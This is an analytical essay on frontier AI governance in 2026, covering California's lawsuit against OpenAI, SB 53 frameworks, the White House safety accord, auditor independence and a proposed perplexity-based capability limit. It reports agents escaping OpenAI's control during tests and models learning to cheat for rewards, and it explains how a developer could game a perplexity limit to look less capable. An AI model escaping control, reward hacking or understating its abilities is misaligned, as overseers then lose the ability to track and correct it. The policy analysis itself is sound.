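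California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pursued the break-in under older laws. He announced a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena for evidence on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November. He argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments" (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

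On its title page, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Unfair competition includes unlawful practices, so the state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed safeguards from them and missed signs that they had escaped. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

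The state also alleges that OpenAI had told the public about only 27 incidents in which agents escaped its control during tests, although it admitted to more than 80 when investigators asked, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both counts use the same definition of an incident, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of them. Outsiders can rarely estimate what share of its accidents a company publishes, and in this case they needed a state investigation to do so.

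The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a separate violation, which could make the total far larger. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

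Suits like this give voluntary promises some legal force. A company that advertises careful testing may have to defend the claim in court, even though no law required it to make the claim, so its lawyers may advise it to promise less.

OpenAI also faces a class action, described in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The plaintiffs rely mainly on a California computer crime law, and cite SB 53 in arguing that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted on their own.

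### Anthropic's second framework

SB 53 gives companies a reason to put less in their published frameworks, because the state can penalise them for breaking those frameworks. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but shortly before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the new requirements and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher calls the compliance framework significantly thinner, because it sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding protections to them.

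Anthropic said in December 2025 that the new framework reflected practices it had followed for years. Its voluntary policy would continue to describe what it considered best practice, even where this went beyond or differed from the law. Keeping the two documents separate is reasonable, because a company that could be fined for missing any goal in its policy would hesitate to set ambitious goals or try methods that might fail.

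But the division also leaves the most demanding promises in voluntary policies, which the state cannot easily enforce. Anthropic's pledge to pause was in its voluntary policy, and the company removed the pledge less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI also keeps a separate document for the practices that California and EU rules cover.

Legislators could reduce the problem by specifying what a framework must contain, such as which dangers need a threshold and what protection must follow. Gallagher would rather leave the technical details to experts, and points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would decide the results it wanted and license competing private bodies to develop ways of achieving them. It would have to prevent those bodies from winning clients by being lenient.

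State AI laws may not last long enough to serve as an outside check. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override them, and it did not propose federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The administration chose another voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which also goes by the name Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is less than 400 words long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four commitments:

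1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and how well they follow their developers' intentions, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
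4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The six companies already followed several of these practices, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. The main advance on the 2023 commitments is the external auditor. In 2023, companies promised to let outside experts attack their models, but they did not promise to let an outsider assess whether their whole system of controls worked.

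Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, attended the White House lunch but did not sign the accord. Microsoft's refusal to sign matters more because it develops its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor and Politico, reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came up with the accord and circulated the draft, and that NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and administration officials helped shape it. So the companies again had a large part in writing their own rules.

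Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties, although according to the text "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers, but Duball notes that Trump omitted the commission from his list of agencies that would deal with bad actors.

The original text also had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

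| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum internal standards into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the accord much easier to check, because a company without an auditor on 1 January will have missed a deadline, however it defines "robust" controls. The last commitment, to hold the board meeting, is softer. Companies only "will aim" to do so, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

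The timetable also leaves little time for an audit to influence the first review. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December and hold the board meeting 31 days later, the day its internal standards are due. The committee would then review compliance before the auditor had tested much, and the companies have set no deadline for auditors to finish. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings.

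The government may still pressure companies that fall behind. The task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told developers in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies have reason to take such warnings seriously, because in June the Commerce Department's order had led Anthropic to suspend two models within days. But this pressure depends on what officials want at the time, and it gives companies little idea of what would count as a breach.

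### Supporters and critics of the accord

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

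Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia doubted that the government should rely so heavily on self-policing when more capable models could cause worse accidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Pascal's objection is harder to answer, because nothing in the accord's four commitments reduces what a company loses by holding back a model while its rivals go ahead.

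In AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish companies that did not comply and pointed out that an audit would not stop accidents. But he also said companies could not simply ignore such codes, especially while calls for regulation were growing. The California suit supports this last point, because it uses OpenAI's public assurances about testing as evidence against the company.

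Some signatories were lukewarm. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord "a start", and Elon Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Having companies assess each other would be better than having them assess themselves, though rivals might go easy on each other if they expected the same in return.

### What an auditor would need

The accord will change little unless its auditors can find problems and report them honestly. They first need standards to audit against, but the companies have promised minimum internal standards, so each company may have its controls checked against rules it wrote itself. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass.

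Financial auditors work from common rules that their clients did not write, so investors can compare two companies' profits. AI has no equivalent rules for measuring risk. An accountant can match an invoice to a payment, but experts still disagree about how to tell whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. An AI auditor could more easily start by checking facts, such as whether the classifiers were running on every platform or whether staff responded to alerts on time. The classifier check might have found the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms within months instead of a year.

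Some standards for audits already exist. The startup AIUC published a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives at large American firms. Miles Brundage's AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes audits with four levels of assurance. The accord doesn't require any particular level, so a brief review of documents and a months-long inspection could both count as an external audit.

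Access largely determines which level an auditor can reach. METR could question Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research only because Anthropic had shown it private figures. Amodei has called for outside teams to get "employee-like access" so they can verify whether a company keeps its commitments. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, so evaluators would no longer depend on an invitation. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI backs the bill.

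An auditor also has to be able to give bad news without losing its income. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts. In response, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors and banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. But companies still choose and pay their auditors.

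Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this system for a random selection of plants. The regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

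The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fees. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. But this probably strengthens the case for independent payment, because an auditor who wants to please a client can do so more easily when the evidence is ambiguous. The White House accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor. The companies could instead pay into a common fund and let another body assign the auditors.

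Removing the fee would not make auditors fully independent. METR did some of its work for Anthropic unpaid, yet its staff worried that a harsh report on OpenAI would discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. People also move between the companies and the organisations that study them. One author of the Carnegie report on SB 53 has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI. The field has so few experts that strict rules against such moves would leave hardly anyone to do the audits, so waiting periods may be more practical.

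Even a good audit doesn't ensure that a company fixes the problems it finds. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". These would include common ways of measuring risk, a channel for telling the right people about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. The accord makes a committee of the company's own board responsible for those fixes.

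### An industry standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a US-led standards body for testing frontier models. He compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American brokers. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, reports that by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an organisation that would test advanced models before release.

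Such a body could fix several weaknesses in company frameworks. It could set one passing standard for every company, instead of each choosing its own, and it could employ testers who did not depend on a single client. A company also couldn't quietly rewrite the standard when its model was about to fail. And if every developer had to wait for the same tests, a careful company would lose less by testing thoroughly.

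But FINRA has powers that a voluntary body would lack. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to join, and FINRA can fine or expel members. Expulsion shuts a firm out of most of the business. FINRA's rules need approval from a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had common codes without any of this, and its members did no better than other companies. Hassabis's comparison therefore works only if the law makes membership a condition of releasing a frontier model, or if large customers refuse to buy from developers outside the body.

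In the same month, Musk proposed that developers, including "three or four of the leading Chinese companies", test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skills to find faults and a strong motive to do so, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them. A developer would also be reluctant to show its best unreleased model to its main competitors. A separate body could run the tests without giving competitors that access.

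A US body would cover only some developers. On 21 September, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, issued a declaration calling for mandatory tests and outside reviews of leading models, AFP reports. The United States and China, which have the leading developers, did not sign it, and neither did Britain, France or Russia.

### A joint limit on how capable models may become

Standards bodies and auditors can check whether a model is safe enough to release, but companies may still feel pressure to build the next one as fast as they can. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before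 passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

The proposal addresses the problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge to pause, which was that stopping alone would put less careful rivals in the lead. In the earlier two-company example, both companies do better if both hold back. A joint limit could get them to do so if each could check whether the other was complying, which would require a measure that gives the same result whoever applies it.

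OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Before each word in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the *N* words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ (with *n* = *N*), its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity, and any model below it would need stronger safeguards. Perplexity is quick to calculate and usually falls predictably as developers use more computing power. A company could therefore estimate before training whether a model would cross the limit, which it can't easily do with tests of dangerous abilities.

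Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own results on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable. He also thought developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained through rewards for succeeding at tasks.

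A developer could game a perplexity test by making its model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model gives the correct word a probability of 1/4 each time, for a perplexity of 4. The developer could spread the probabilities more evenly, so that the correct word gets 1/8 and the perplexity rises to 8. If the words kept the same ranking by probability, the model's first choice would never change, and it would be just as capable as before. Testers could catch this trick if they could examine the model closely, but they would have to expect others.

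Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is more serious, because a company could exploit it without cheating. Such training can make a model much better at programming or hacking while barely changing how well it predicts ordinary text, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in the abilities that safety frameworks cover. A company that had reached the limit would have a strong incentive to put its computing power into reinforcement learning, and models trained this way sometimes learn to get rewards by cheating.

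Developers could combine perplexity with tests of specific abilities, such as finding software flaws or doing AI research. This would cover more of what matters but bring back the arguments over ambiguous results that a single number was supposed to avoid. Developers would also have to decide how to treat those that refused to join, and they might need the government's approval, since antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

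Any version of the limit would have to cover models that companies use only internally, or a developer could exceed it without releasing anything. Someone outside each company would therefore need to know about every large training run and be able to test the resulting model. Outsiders now get such access only when a company invites them.
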